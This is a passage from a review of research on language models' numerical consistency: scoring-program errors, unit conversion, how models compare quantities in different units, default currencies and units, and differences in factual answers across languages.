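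Atta-Duncan then audited the rejected replies. The audit removed bold and similar formatting, accepted "FINAL" in lower case, rewrote ordinary scientific notation as computer notation, and ran the same program again. Accuracy on the scientific-notation problems rose to between 88.6% and 99.6%, and Mistral's rose from 0.5% to 99.6%. The audit could change how a number was written but not its value, so "3630 meters" was still wrong and Mistral's score on converted units stayed at 69.9%. (The tables above use the audited scores.)

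The two copies of Qwen3.5-9B hit the limit of 1,024 tokens on 85 and 110 of the scientific-notation problems, and the audit could not recover these unfinished answers. Without those replies, their accuracy would be 98.6% and 99.6%, so most of their apparent weakness with scientific notation may come from the limit. The limit also explains why the larger Qwen model seems less consistent than the smaller one. Outside the scientific-notation template, the three Qwen systems failed on nearly the same number of problems (120, 109 and 119 of 2,600).

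A scoring program that cannot read one number format will make a model look inconsistent, because models tend to copy the format used in the question. Misreadings that are equally common in every version lower accuracy without favouring one version. The same problem can arise between languages. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) gave several models word problems in 11 languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but only 80.0% in French. The scoring program treated every full stop as a decimal point, so it read "2.000", which can mean two thousand in French, as 2. Fixing this raised the French score by 10 points. After they also corrected mistakes in the problems and translations, the gap between English and French was 1.2 points. The Bengali score of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B rose from 45.2% to 91.2%, mainly because the original program had not matched Bengali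 digits with the digits 0–9.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, applied metamorphic testing to the scoring programs themselves. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that could not change their value and checked whether four programs still accepted them. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% across the programs. One configuration of Math-Verify, a widely used tool, rejected all answers in scientific notation, while another accepted them all. Most of Math-Verify's errors involved spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. A different program accepted some wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000. That tolerance is too loose for a problem with an exact answer, though it would be strict for an estimate.

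*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of answer-checking programs, concludes that rule-based ones err mostly by rejecting correct answers. It cites *TinyV* (2025), which audited 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct. The most common causes of these mistaken rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation.

Rigid scoring may also have exaggerated how much rewording affects models. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 2 a multiple-choice science test with 12 different wordings of the instructions. The standard deviation of its accuracy across wordings was 28 percentage points under rigid scoring, but half a point when another language model scored the answers. On a mathematics test, however, scores from a well-designed rule-based program were about as stable as those from the language model.

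Some testers now use a model judge for mathematics too. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the testing platform MathArena replaced its rule-based program with one based on a model judge in August 2026.

### Does disagreement reveal wrong answers?

If a model's answers change when a problem is restated, a user might take that as a warning that the model has got the problem wrong. Atta-Duncan tested this idea in a separate experiment of 9,000 calls, using 120 problems and the same five systems. It compared three ways of spending three calls on a problem:

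- asking the standard version three times, with random sampling
- asking the standard version and two paraphrases with the same numbers and units
- asking the standard version and two restatements, usually one with fractions and one with converted units

The final answer was the one that at least two of the three calls gave. Atta-Duncan flagged each trial in which the three calls did not all agree and checked whether its final answer was wrong. The paraphrases and the restatements each had 1,200 trials, half with random sampling and half at temperature 0.

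The restatements raised 122 flags. One caught a wrong final answer, and the other 121 were false alarms. The paraphrases raised 15 flags, all false alarms. Atta-Duncan also measured the average error rate as a system moves from answering only the problems with the most agreement to answering all of them. This average was zero for paraphrases on every system, and zero or very nearly zero for restatements.

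There were so few wrong final answers that neither method could do much better than the other. The restatements raised more false alarms, probably because they made some problems harder. If a model got the fraction version wrong but the other two right, the majority answer was correct and the flag was a false alarm.

The 121 flags were false alarms only as warnings about the final answer. Wherever readable answers disagreed, the model was still inconsistent.

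The choice of problems also limits what the experiment can show. It left out scientific notation, and for Fraction of Capacity it used percentages instead of converted units, which removed one of the two cases where Mistral had failed most often. Restatements might be more useful on problems where models are often wrong. *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (2026) reports that five answers to rephrased questions disagreed on 27.4% of questions, compared with 22.8% when the question stayed the same, and that rephrasing improved accuracy. Adding random character errors raised disagreement to 37.8%, but accuracy was lower than with rephrasing, so more disagreement is not always better.

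### Earlier and larger models

Models already had trouble with the relative sizes of units in 2024. *NUMCoT* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models, including ChatGPT and three versions of Llama 2, on conversions such as "856 grams = ? milligrams". Harder questions mixed units, for example by adding 81 days to 4 days and 387 hours. ChatGPT got 48% of the English questions right with a plain prompt, and 77% when the prompt included "Let's think step by step". Most errors came from misjudging the ratio between two units, such as overlooking that a decimetre is ten centimetres.

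Adding the conversion factors to a prompt with four worked examples did not help ChatGPT in English. Its score fell from 80% to 76%. As with Mistral and volumes, this suggests that knowing the factors was not the main difficulty.

Step-by-step reasoning made ChatGPT worse at converting between numerals and words. Its accuracy at turning English number words into digits fell from 100% to 68%. Xu and colleagues argue that the task needs little reasoning, so a longer reply mostly adds chances to make a mistake. Step-by-step reasoning may therefore help with units in particular, and future work could test whether it fixes Mistral's errors. NUMCoT's scores are not directly comparable with Atta-Duncan's because it uses different questions and numbers that run into the trillions. It also measured conversion accuracy but did not check whether models give the same answer to one problem in two units.

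*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) used a different kind of test and included larger models. The 13 models received half-finished solutions to school word problems, with one result switched to another unit. For example, in a problem about how many hours Larry jogs, the partial solution gave his total as 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes. Over 100 problems, the switch lowered accuracy by 1 percentage point for Mistral Large, 2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8 points for GPT-5.2. Accuracy fell by 20 points for GPT-4o-mini and 33 for the small model Ministral 3B, and only these two drops were statistically significant. Many of the questions didn't specify a unit for the answer, so some of the "errors" may have been correct answers in an unexpected unit.

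Unfamiliar number formats can also make large models fail at arithmetic. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B the same arithmetic problems in ordinary digits and in 20 other scripts, including Thai and Bengali. The other scripts lowered accuracy by roughly 66–87% on average. The models could rewrite such numbers in ordinary digits 77–92% of the time, so most of them could read the digits but often failed to calculate with them. Accuracy improved most when the prompt stated which digit corresponds to which. Changing only the separators usually lowered accuracy less. When the models had to answer in the format of the question, they did worst on numbers like 922.436,38, where the comma and the full stop swap their usual English roles. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy by 20–60%.

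Atta-Duncan tested only a few open models, most of them small, and none of the strongest models of late 2026. The results come from a single run on artificial problems, using compressed copies of the models, mostly with reasoning turned off. Scientific notation, percentages and number words each appear in only one template, so their effects could depend on that template.

The problems also require no estimation, because the prompt gives every quantity needed. A model that converts perfectly could still give inconsistent answers when it has to recall or estimate a quantity.

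## How models compare quantities in different units

To decide whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger, most people would convert 1.2 m to 120 cm and compare 120 with 110. A language model might do something similar internally, converting both lengths to a common scale before comparing them (the *convert-first* account). On the *separate-cue* account, the model compares the numerals with each other and the units with each other, then adds up the results without ever working out either length. The larger numeral favours 110 cm and the larger unit favours 1.2 m, so the model's answer depends on which cue is stronger.

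The two accounts usually predict the same answer. For example, 500 m has both a larger numeral and a larger unit than 3 cm. Their predictions differ when the cues conflict and the quantities are close, as with 110 cm and 1.2 m. A model that converts accurately would give the same answer whichever units the question uses, but a model that relies on rough cues might change its answer if the question gave 1.2 m as 120 cm.

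### The margin between two quantities

In June 2026, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested both accounts on seven open models. They measure how far apart two quantities are with a margin. Let r₁ and r₂ be the numerals, u₁ and u₂ the units, and s(u) the size of a unit relative to a base unit such as the metre. Then

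margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s(u₁) − log s(u₂),

with logarithms to base 10. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, this gives 2.041 − 0.079 − 2 − 0 = −0.038, or about −0.04. The negative sign means that 1.2 m is larger. The margin depends only on the ratio of the two quantities, so −0.04 means that 1.2 m is about 1.09 times as long, and a margin of 1 would mean a tenfold difference. Logarithms also seem to suit the models. Sasaki and colleagues could read the margin from a model's internal state far more accurately in this form than as a plain difference in metres, and *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) argues that models encode the size of numbers on a broadly logarithmic scale.

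The four terms can be grouped in two ways:

- by quantity, as in the convert-first account: (log r₁ + log s(u₁)) − (log r₂ + log s(u₂)) = 0.041 − 0.079
- by numerals and units, as in the separate-cue account: (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s(u₁) − log s(u₂)) = 1.962 − 2

Both sums are exact, so a model that relied on separate cues would always be right if it had the exact size of both differences and weighted them equally. It would make errors only if it used rough versions of the differences, such as which numeral is larger but not by how much.

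### Accuracy near equality

The questions covered five groups of units: metric lengths, imperial lengths, metric masses, mixed metric and imperial lengths, and mixed metric and imperial masses. Five of the seven models were base models, which have learned only to continue text. These were Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. The other two were versions of Qwen3 trained further to follow instructions. Each model had to answer immediately with one of the two quantities.

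All seven models were accurate when the quantities were far apart and less accurate as the quantities got closer. The table breaks down results from follow-up tests, which focused on Qwen3-4B-Base. Guessing would score 50%.

| Larger quantity ÷ smaller | Accuracy when writing out the quantity | Accuracy when choosing A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.6 | 75–79% | 79–82% |
| 1.6 to 3.2 | 87–88% | 91–93% |
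| 3.2 to 10 | 92–93% | 97–99% |
| 10 to 100 | 100% | 100% |

Comparisons between metric and imperial units tended to be harder for models than comparisons within one system. Models often did better with "centimeter" than with "cm", and better when asked for the larger quantity than for the smaller. Swapping the order of the two quantities changed Qwen3-4B-Base's choice in 6.1% of 5,000 questions. Removing trailing zeros, so that 1.230 became 1.23, changed 1.7% of answers to the questions that had them.

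The fall in accuracy doesn't show which account is right, because a model that converted both quantities to a common scale but represented their sizes imprecisely would also make most of its mistakes on close comparisons.

### Predicting the model's preferences

To separate the accounts, Sasaki and colleagues measured how much more probable the model made the first quantity than the second as an answer to each question, using the difference in average log-probability per token. They used 20,000 comparisons to fit regressions, simple formulas that predict this preference from chosen features of the question, and tested them on 5,000 new comparisons. The preference should follow the true margin or the two sizes on a common scale if the model converts first, whereas features of the numerals and units should predict it better if the model uses separate cues.

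These results are for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. "Near the boundary" means the larger quantity was at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

| Features in the regression | Variance explained, all examples | Variance explained near the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 69.0% | 2.2% |
| Both sizes on a common scale | 69.2% | 3.5% |
| Exact numeral and unit differences | 71.2% | 6.3% |
| Which numeral is larger and which unit is larger | 81.7% | 76.3% |

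The features in the last row are *signed cues*, which give the direction of each difference but not its size. They predict the model's preferences best, even though they leave out most of the information needed for a correct answer.

The questions "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "130 cm or 1.2 m" have identical signed cues, because the first quantity has the larger numeral and the smaller unit in both. A model that used only these cues would choose the same side both times and get one question wrong. When two quantities in different metric units are nearly equal, the larger numeral always belongs to the smaller unit, so the cues conflict. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on close pairs was well above 50%, so it can't have relied on signed cues alone unless many of those pairs shared a unit.

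The 2.2% figure makes the convert-first account look worse than it is. The true margin barely varies near the boundary, so a straight-line formula based on it can explain little of the variance there, even if the model converts accurately and its preference flips abruptly where the margin crosses zero. Sasaki and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with small neural networks, which can fit abrupt changes. Near the boundary, the true margin and the two sizes on a common scale then each explained 36% of the variance, against 74% for the numeral and unit differences. This gap was half as wide as with the straight-line formula, but still large. With another curved formula, the true margin explained slightly more variance than the numeral and unit differences over all examples (83% against 82%) but far less near the boundary (9% against 73%).

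When the lengths mixed metric and imperial units, signed cues also failed, predicting preferences near the boundary worse than always guessing the average. Features that recorded the rough size of each difference explained 30% of the variation, and all the cues together explained 64%. The signed cues likely failed because some of these units are close in size. A yard is 0.914 m, so knowing that a metre is the larger unit barely helps to determine which length is greater.

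The general pattern held in other models. In six of them, for metric lengths, the signed cues explained between 35% and 54% of the variance that the true margin did not explain, while the two sizes on a common scale explained at most 2%.

### Changing the internal state

A regression can show that cues predict the answer without showing that the model uses them. For stronger evidence, Sasaki and colleagues altered the model's internal state, the list of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. They used distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The method learns which part of the state carries a piece of information, even when that information is spread over many of the numbers.

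Suppose the model is answering "Which is larger, 8 m or 3 m?" The experimenters run two other questions through it and copy part of the state from each:

1. From "500 m or 5 m", they copy the part that supposedly carries the numeral difference, which is +2.
2. From "4 mm or 6 m", they copy the part that supposedly carries the unit difference, which is −3.
3. They put both parts into the state for the original question and let the model finish.

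The two differences add up to −1, which favours the second quantity. If the copied parts contain the information they are supposed to, the model will now answer "3 m", although 8 m is larger.

The answers matched such predictions most often when the researchers altered the state at the end of the second quantity. On a matched set of questions, averaged over three layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, 89.1% of answers matched when the copied parts represented the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units. The match rate was 80.8% when they represented the two sizes on a common scale and 77.7% when they represented the two numerals and two units separately, compared with 50% by chance. It fell to about chance when the researchers swapped the two copied parts or chose parts at random, so the result depended on having found the right parts. The ranking was the same in the other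 models and groups of units they tested.

In the experiment, changing the information about numeral and unit differences changed the answer, which supports the claim that this information can affect it. The experiment does not show that the model combines the differences roughly. The predictions used the exact differences, whose sum is the true margin, so a model that combined them perfectly could also have passed. The evidence for rough cues comes from the regressions.

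The experiment also doesn't rule out conversion. The common-scale version scored far above chance, and Sasaki and colleagues accept that exact and rough methods may coexist in one model. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) found that models can hold information about size that their answers don't reflect. When asked questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, seven open models with 7–8 billion parameters were right only 50–70% of the time, but simple classifiers applied to their internal states identified the larger number over 90% of the time. GPT-4.1 answered 94% correctly. The study did not test units, but a model could likewise have a common scale for lengths without using it reliably.

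Two papers also raise a more general doubt about the method. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network on a simple logical task and found that incompatible algorithms could pass this kind of test perfectly. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mappings can be arbitrarily complex. Sasaki and colleagues avoided that extreme result by allowing only linear mappings, but their conclusion then depends on the model storing the relevant information linearly. Their results favour separate cues over the alternatives they tried, but do not identify the model's procedure.

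### When a prompt gives a unit a new value

Any method of comparing quantities in different units depends on the sizes of those units. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) tested whether a prompt can override the sizes a model has memorised. They redefined 16 units, for example by telling a model that a minute has 100 seconds, and then asked questions such as how many seconds are in two minutes. The right answer is 200, and a model that uses the memorised value will answer 120. Harder questions took several steps, such as finding how many seconds a marathon takes at a given speed in metres per minute.

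The 18 models, including Llama 3.1, Mistral and Claude 3, are now old. The published rates for units cover the two more extreme kinds of redefinition, one of which mostly used impossible values, such as a minute of −50 seconds. When models answered freely, without worked examples or a request to reason step by step, they gave the answer based on the memorised value in 0% to 62.5% of cases. Mistral 7B had the highest rate, on the easiest questions with impossible values. Llama 3.1 405B never gave such answers on the easiest questions, but did on up to 25% of the hardest.

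Offering the memorised answer as a multiple-choice option made the problem worse. On the hardest questions with impossible values, the rate for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 12.5% to 62.5%. Each rate comes from only 16 questions, so one answer changes it by 6.25 percentage points.

Stringli and colleagues report that larger models keep memorised values more often, and their results for physical and mathematical constants support this. When they told Llama models to give one constant the value of another, such as setting π to the value of Planck's constant, the share of memorised answers to the hardest questions rose from 20% for the 8B model to 53% for the 405B model. But the published free-answer rates for units don't show the same trend. Mistral Large never had a higher rate than Mistral 7B, nor did Llama 405B have a higher rate than Llama 8B.

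A similar failure occurs when the units keep their usual values but a measurement changes. *QuantiPhy* (2025) gave models a video and one physical measurement and asked them to work out another quantity. It then multiplied the given measurement by factors from 0.001 to 700. The right answer changes by the same factor, so this directly tests equivariance. Most models' scores fell by 80%, and their answers stayed close to realistic values.

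The two experiments suggest that models may rely on familiar unit sizes even when the prompt supplies different ones. Neither experiment favours one account of unit comparison over the other, because a model could use a memorised unit size either to convert both quantities or to compare the units separately.

### Models that write out the conversion

The errors near equality should mostly disappear if a model converts both quantities to the same unit before answering, for example by writing "1.2 m = 120 cm". The larger numeral then always belongs to the larger quantity. Yuchi and colleagues found that models compared numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy.

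Sample answers that Sasaki and colleagues give from the reasoning model Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 are consistent with this. When asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, the model converted the first length to 45.97 mm and chose correctly. It also converted when comparing 53.358 cm with 0.047 mm, but noted that 0.047 mm was a tiny fraction of a millimetre. Sasaki and colleagues report no accuracy figures for this model and leave the internal workings of reasoning models to future research. They also tested none of the leading models of late 2026.

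Writing out the conversion adds another chance for error, as with the power-of-ten errors that Atta-Duncan found in word problems. Models also differ in whether they correct a change of unit in their working. Aravindan and Kejriwal switched partial solutions from minutes to seconds. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that the problem used minutes and corrected the result. In another, GPT-4o-mini continued in seconds and answered a question about minutes with 9,600 seconds.

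Models can keep using memorised values even when they reason in writing. In Stringli and colleagues' tests, asking models to think step by step did not stop them from using memorised constants. The researchers argue that it did help more capable models with units, but their evidence is indirect, because it shows only that with this prompting, models that did better on the original questions no longer tended to keep more memorised values. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a prompt changed the order of operations in arithmetic, and the accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. In the written reasoning that the study examined, the model applied the usual order instead of the new one.

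A model can make the same mistake with units by writing "1 minute = 60 seconds" after the prompt has said otherwise. The answer will then be wrong even if every later step is correct. The memorised value is right for ordinary conversions, so this matters mainly when the prompt gives a different one, such as a recent exchange rate.

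## Facts requested in other currencies, measures and languages

To give Germany's GDP per head in Vietnamese dong, a model has to recall both the GDP per head and the exchange rate, then multiply them. In 2025, Bui and colleagues put questions like this to seven open models, all old by late 2026: Llama 3.3 70B, two sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two sizes of Aya Expanse, a multilingual model.

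| Quantity | Number of facts | Units |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per head in 2021 | 148 | 112 currencies |
| Food prices in countries that use kilograms | 2,413 | 10 weights |
| Food prices in the US | 369 | 10 weights |
| Distances between cities in Germany, Russia, China and Japan | 3,120 | 10 lengths |
| Distances between US cities | 780 | 10 lengths |

The food questions kept the price in the local currency and changed only the weight. One example is the price in naira of one geun (a Korean unit of 600 grams) of steak in Nigeria. The model had to reply with a number alone, so it could not write out a conversion, and the prompts did not include the size of unfamiliar units. The questions about the "distance" between two cities did not specify a straight line or a road, so some errors may come from the question itself.

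### Default units

A model's *default unit* for a kind of quantity is the unit it uses when the question doesn't specify one. Bui and colleagues tested for these defaults by asking the same questions without units. For GDP, 80% of answers were in US dollars and 17% in the country's own currency. Food prices were always per pound for the US and per kilogram for the other countries. Distances in Germany, Russia, China and Japan were always in kilometres, but for US cities 73% were in miles and 27% in kilometres.

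For weights and lengths, then, models mostly default to the units used in the place the question mentions, which may not suit the person asking. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested whether models adapt their units to the user. The test conversations included hints about the user's country, such as a French phone number, followed by a question about a picture, such as what temperature it showed. The models included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4.

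After a single hint, the best models of each family named the user's country about 80% of the time, but the share of answers in that country's units rose much more slowly. Telling the models to work out the user's background before answering closed the gap. Without hints, the models that guessed a country guessed the US most often, yet they answered mainly in metric units. The test scored only the units, not the numbers, but it suggests that users who want a particular unit often have to ask for it, and the accuracy of the number then depends on which unit they name.

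### Accuracy outside the default unit

Bui and colleagues scored accuracy by how far an answer was from the true value:

score = 100 × (1 − average of min(|p − y| / y, 1))

Here y is the true value and p is the model's answer, converted to the same unit as y. If the true distance is 1,000 km, an answer of 900 km scores 90 and an answer of 500 km scores 50. The "1" inside the minimum caps the penalty, so answers of 2,000 km and 2 million km both score zero, and a few absurd answers can't dominate the average.

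The measure penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. An answer of half the true value scores 50 points, and an answer of double the true value scores zero. If a model gives the price per kilogram when asked for the price per pound, its answer is 2.2 times the right price and scores zero. The opposite mistake gives 45% of the right price and scores 45.

The models did best with the default unit in 28 of the 35 combinations of model and dataset, and the lead over the next-best unit was statistically significant in 22 of those. Another unit did significantly better only once, when Qwen2.5 7B gave US distances in kilometres. The table shows average scores for the seven models.

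| Dataset | Default unit | Other units |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per head | US dollar 63 | Euro 53, pound sterling 47, country's own currency 39, Sudanese pound 1 |
| Food, kilogram countries | Kilogram 42 | Pound 25, jin (Chinese) 19 |
| Food, US | Pound 66 | Kilogram 57, jin 41 |
| Distances, four countries | Kilometre 64 | Mile 55, li (Chinese) 45, ken (Japanese) 1 |
| Distances, US | Mile 79 | Kilometre 78, li 47, ken 2 |

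Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 on food prices per kilogram but only 29 on the same prices per pound. On US food prices, it scored 75 per kilogram and 73 per pound. If it had given the US price per pound both times, it would have scored far less than 75 per kilogram. An inability to convert between pounds and kilograms is therefore unlikely to explain the drop from 57 to 29.

A model can get a decent score in an obscure unit without converting anything. The vyersta, an old Russian unit, is 1.067 km, so a model that ignored the word and answered in kilometres would be only about 7% too high. The average score for distances in vyersta was 42. A ken is 1.8 metres, so a model that answered in kilometres would score almost nothing, and the scores for ken were indeed that low. The scores alone don't show whether a model ignored the ken or didn't know its length.

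The currency scores rise with national income. The three largest models averaged 43 points in the currencies of high-income countries, 34 points more than in those of low-income countries. A model that gives a fairly good answer in dollars would give a user in Sudan a nearly worthless one in the local currency.

### What unequal scores prove

As with coverage, a difference in scores between units proves that some of a model's answers contradict each other, and its size sets a minimum on how much the answers differ on average. If two answers to a question differ by 10% of the true value, their scores can differ by at most 10 points. Llama's scores for kilograms and pounds differ by 28 points, so its two prices for the same food must differ, on average, by at least 28% of the true price.

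Equal scores in two units do not prove that a model's answers agree. If the true distance is 1,000 km, a model could answer 500 km to one question and 932 miles, which is 1,500 km, to the other. Both answers score 50, but one distance is three times the other. Bui and colleagues compared the errors in miles and kilometres but not the answers themselves, so the nearly equal results for US cities could include many such pairs.

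To convert dollars to Uzbek som, a model also needs the exchange rate, which was about 10,600 som to the dollar in 2021. If it lacks that rate, a wrong answer in som shows a missing fact rather than a failure to use a known conversion. A tester could distinguish the two by also asking for the exchange rate. If the model's GDP estimate in dollars multiplied by the rate it gives does not match its GDP estimate in som, its answers are inconsistent, whatever the true rate was.

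Changing the currency matters less when the prompt supplies all the prices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used several American models' choices between priced options to infer how much they would pay for features such as a view. Converting the prices from Hong Kong to US dollars made some estimates more extreme and others less so, but the results were broadly similar. Both currencies are familiar, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with som.

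### Converting step by step

A model that must answer at once has to do any conversion internally, and Sasaki and colleagues found signs that models use rough cues when they compare quantities that way. Bui and colleagues tried two methods of getting models to write out the conversion. The first used separate prompts to ask for the fact in the default unit, the conversion rate, and then the converted figure, copying each answer into a later prompt. The second asked the model, in a single prompt, to explain before answering.

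The next table shows the percentage by which scores in other units fell below the score in the default unit. The large models have at least 70 billion parameters and the small ones at most 32 billion.

| Models and default unit | Immediate answer | Separate prompts | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, US dollar | −72% | 0% | +1% |
| Large, kilogram | −59% | −5% | −8% |
| Large, pound | −29% | −5% | −9% |
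| Large, kilometre | −58% | −8% | −4% |
| Large, mile | −73% | −7% | −8% |
| Small, US dollar | −77% | −31% | −44% |
| Small, kilogram | −33% | −18% | −14% |
| Small, pound | −34% | −19% | −33% |
| Small, kilometre | −64% | −32% | −42% |
| Small, mile | −74% | −35% | −50% |

Writing out the steps removed almost all of the deficit for the three large models. Neither method gave the models any new information, so they must have known most of the exchange rates well enough but failed to use them when answering at once. The small models also improved, but they still had a large deficit on miles and kilometres as well as on currencies, so unknown exchange rates can't be their only difficulty.

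The models' explanations started from dollars in 91% of currency questions. This should make the answers agree more often, though a model can still start from a different dollar figure each time. Bui and colleagues did not measure agreement.

Longer answers also cost more. At one provider's prices for Llama 3.3 70B, explaining before answering about quadrupled the cost of a currency question compared with giving only a number (a 302% increase), and roughly tripled the cost for weights and lengths. Bui and colleagues argue that this is unfair, because people who use the default unit get an accurate answer cheaply, while many of those who pay extra live in poorer countries.

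The argument is weaker for a single question, since a bare number takes so few tokens that even four times as many is a small amount. The extra tokens matter more to a company that processes millions of questions. Many newer models also reason before answering whatever the unit, so the difference in token use may have shrunk since 2025, but that would need measuring. A conversion tool would avoid most of the extra token use. Bui and colleagues accept that such tools work better, but expect people to keep asking the chatbot.

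### Changing the language

Most people who think in won or lira don't ask questions in English. A model that struggles with won in English might do better in Korean, where the training text mentions won more often. Bui and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Aya 32B, with prompts in Korean, Turkish, Chinese and Japanese. In each language, they compared units from the matching country with the default unit.

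Scores were still significantly lower with the local unit in 27 of 30 comparisons. Llama scored 38 points lower in won than in dollars when asked in Korean, and 57 points lower in lira when asked in Turkish. Matching the language to the unit did not consistently help. Asking in Korean instead of English narrowed Llama's gap between kilograms and geun from 30 points to 22, but asking in Chinese instead of English widened its gap between kilometres and li from 14 points to 20.

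This design changed language and unit together, so it cannot show the effect of language alone. That requires asking for the same quantity in the same unit in two languages. Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) did this in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* by asking GPT-3.5 how many people were killed in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes against Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes against Kurds. They asked every question 50 times in each side's language to separate the effect of language from random variation.

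GPT-3.5's estimates of death tolls from airstrikes were on average 34% lower when asked in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. For a single airstrike, a 34% gap means that at least one of the two estimates is off by a factor of 1.23 or more. The model was also more likely to deny that an attack had happened, or to describe a different one, when asked in the attacker's language. Counting those replies as zero deaths would widen the average gap to more than 50%. GPT-4 showed the same pattern in a smaller check, but no equally direct test exists for the leading models of late 2026.

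The higher numbers were not more accurate. For Israeli airstrikes that Arabic newspapers covered, the death tolls GPT-3.5 gave in Arabic were well above the newspapers' counts, which agreed with a database of armed conflicts. Steinert and Kazenwadel conclude that the model failed to connect each airstrike with its own death toll and probably used figures from better-known attacks or running totals. Different attacks are well known in different languages, which would explain why the answers differ between languages.

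### Newer models and missing knowledge

The best evidence on newer models is a test on official statistics. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models 100 questions, mostly with numerical answers such as fertility rates and population counts. Native speakers wrote the questions in Nigerian languages, and the team translated them into English. Each question also had versions about the UK and the US. The table shows the percentage of questions about Nigeria that the six largest models got right.

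| Model | English | Nigerian Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Grok 4.6 | 29 | 23 | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 15 | 17 | 13 | 9 | 5 |

Even in English, no model got more than 29% right. The models knew more about the UK and the US. On the matching questions about US statistics, average accuracy across all eight models fell from 50% in English to 27% in Yorùbá, so in at least 23% of cases a model gave the right figure in English but a wrong one, or none, in Yorùbá. The strongest models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, kept nearly all their accuracy on the UK and US questions, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept about a third.

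Afolabi and colleagues also asked the questions about Nigeria in the Nigerian languages but requested the answer in English. Average accuracy changed by less than two points in every language, so the errors in Yorùbá did not come from trouble writing numbers in it. Average accuracy on the same facts was 20% in English and 11% in Yorùbá, so some models evidently had the figure but did not retrieve it when asked in Yorùbá. Afolabi and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá doesn't know the fact.

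GPT-5.6's similar scores of 28% in English and 31% in Igbo don't show that it answered the same questions correctly in both languages. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a benchmark in 31 languages, measured this overlap as the share of questions answered correctly in both of two languages, out of those answered correctly in at least one. The share was below 50% even for the best models of the time. If a model gets 40% right in each language and the overlap is exactly half, it gets about 27% of questions right in both languages and another 27% right in only one, despite equal accuracy.

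Overlap counts only correct answers, but a measure of consistency should also distinguish wrong answers that agree from wrong answers that are far apart. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that a perfectly accurate model is necessarily consistent, so a gain in consistency may simply result from better accuracy. It proposes comparing methods separately on pairs where both answers are right, one is right or neither is. When a question has a single exact number as its answer, two right answers must agree and a right answer must disagree with a wrong one, so only pairs with two wrong answers add information about consistency. Most pairs for Nigerian statistics are of this kind.

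Part of the disagreement between languages is ordinary variation between runs. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) drew 32 answers to each maths problem in each language and found more agreement within a language than across languages. The gap remained after training that improved both kinds of agreement.

Repeated answers can also show whether a model's uncertainty changes with the language. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) collected repeated answers from four open models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Maverick, and compared how often each answer appeared in each language. It found that the models' factual answers were "systematically unstable" across languages. Its measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is zero when the frequencies are identical and largest when the two languages share no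 answers. This works for names, but with numerical estimates it would treat 1,010 km as no closer to 1,000 km than 5,000 km is. A test of numerical estimates should compare medians and quantiles.

### Numeral scripts and separators

Changing the language can also change the digits or punctuation, which can cause errors by itself. Reddy and colleagues found large drops in accuracy when they rewrote the digits of 336 sums but kept the prompt in English. NaijaFacts largely avoids this problem because its reference answers use the digits 0–9 in all five languages.

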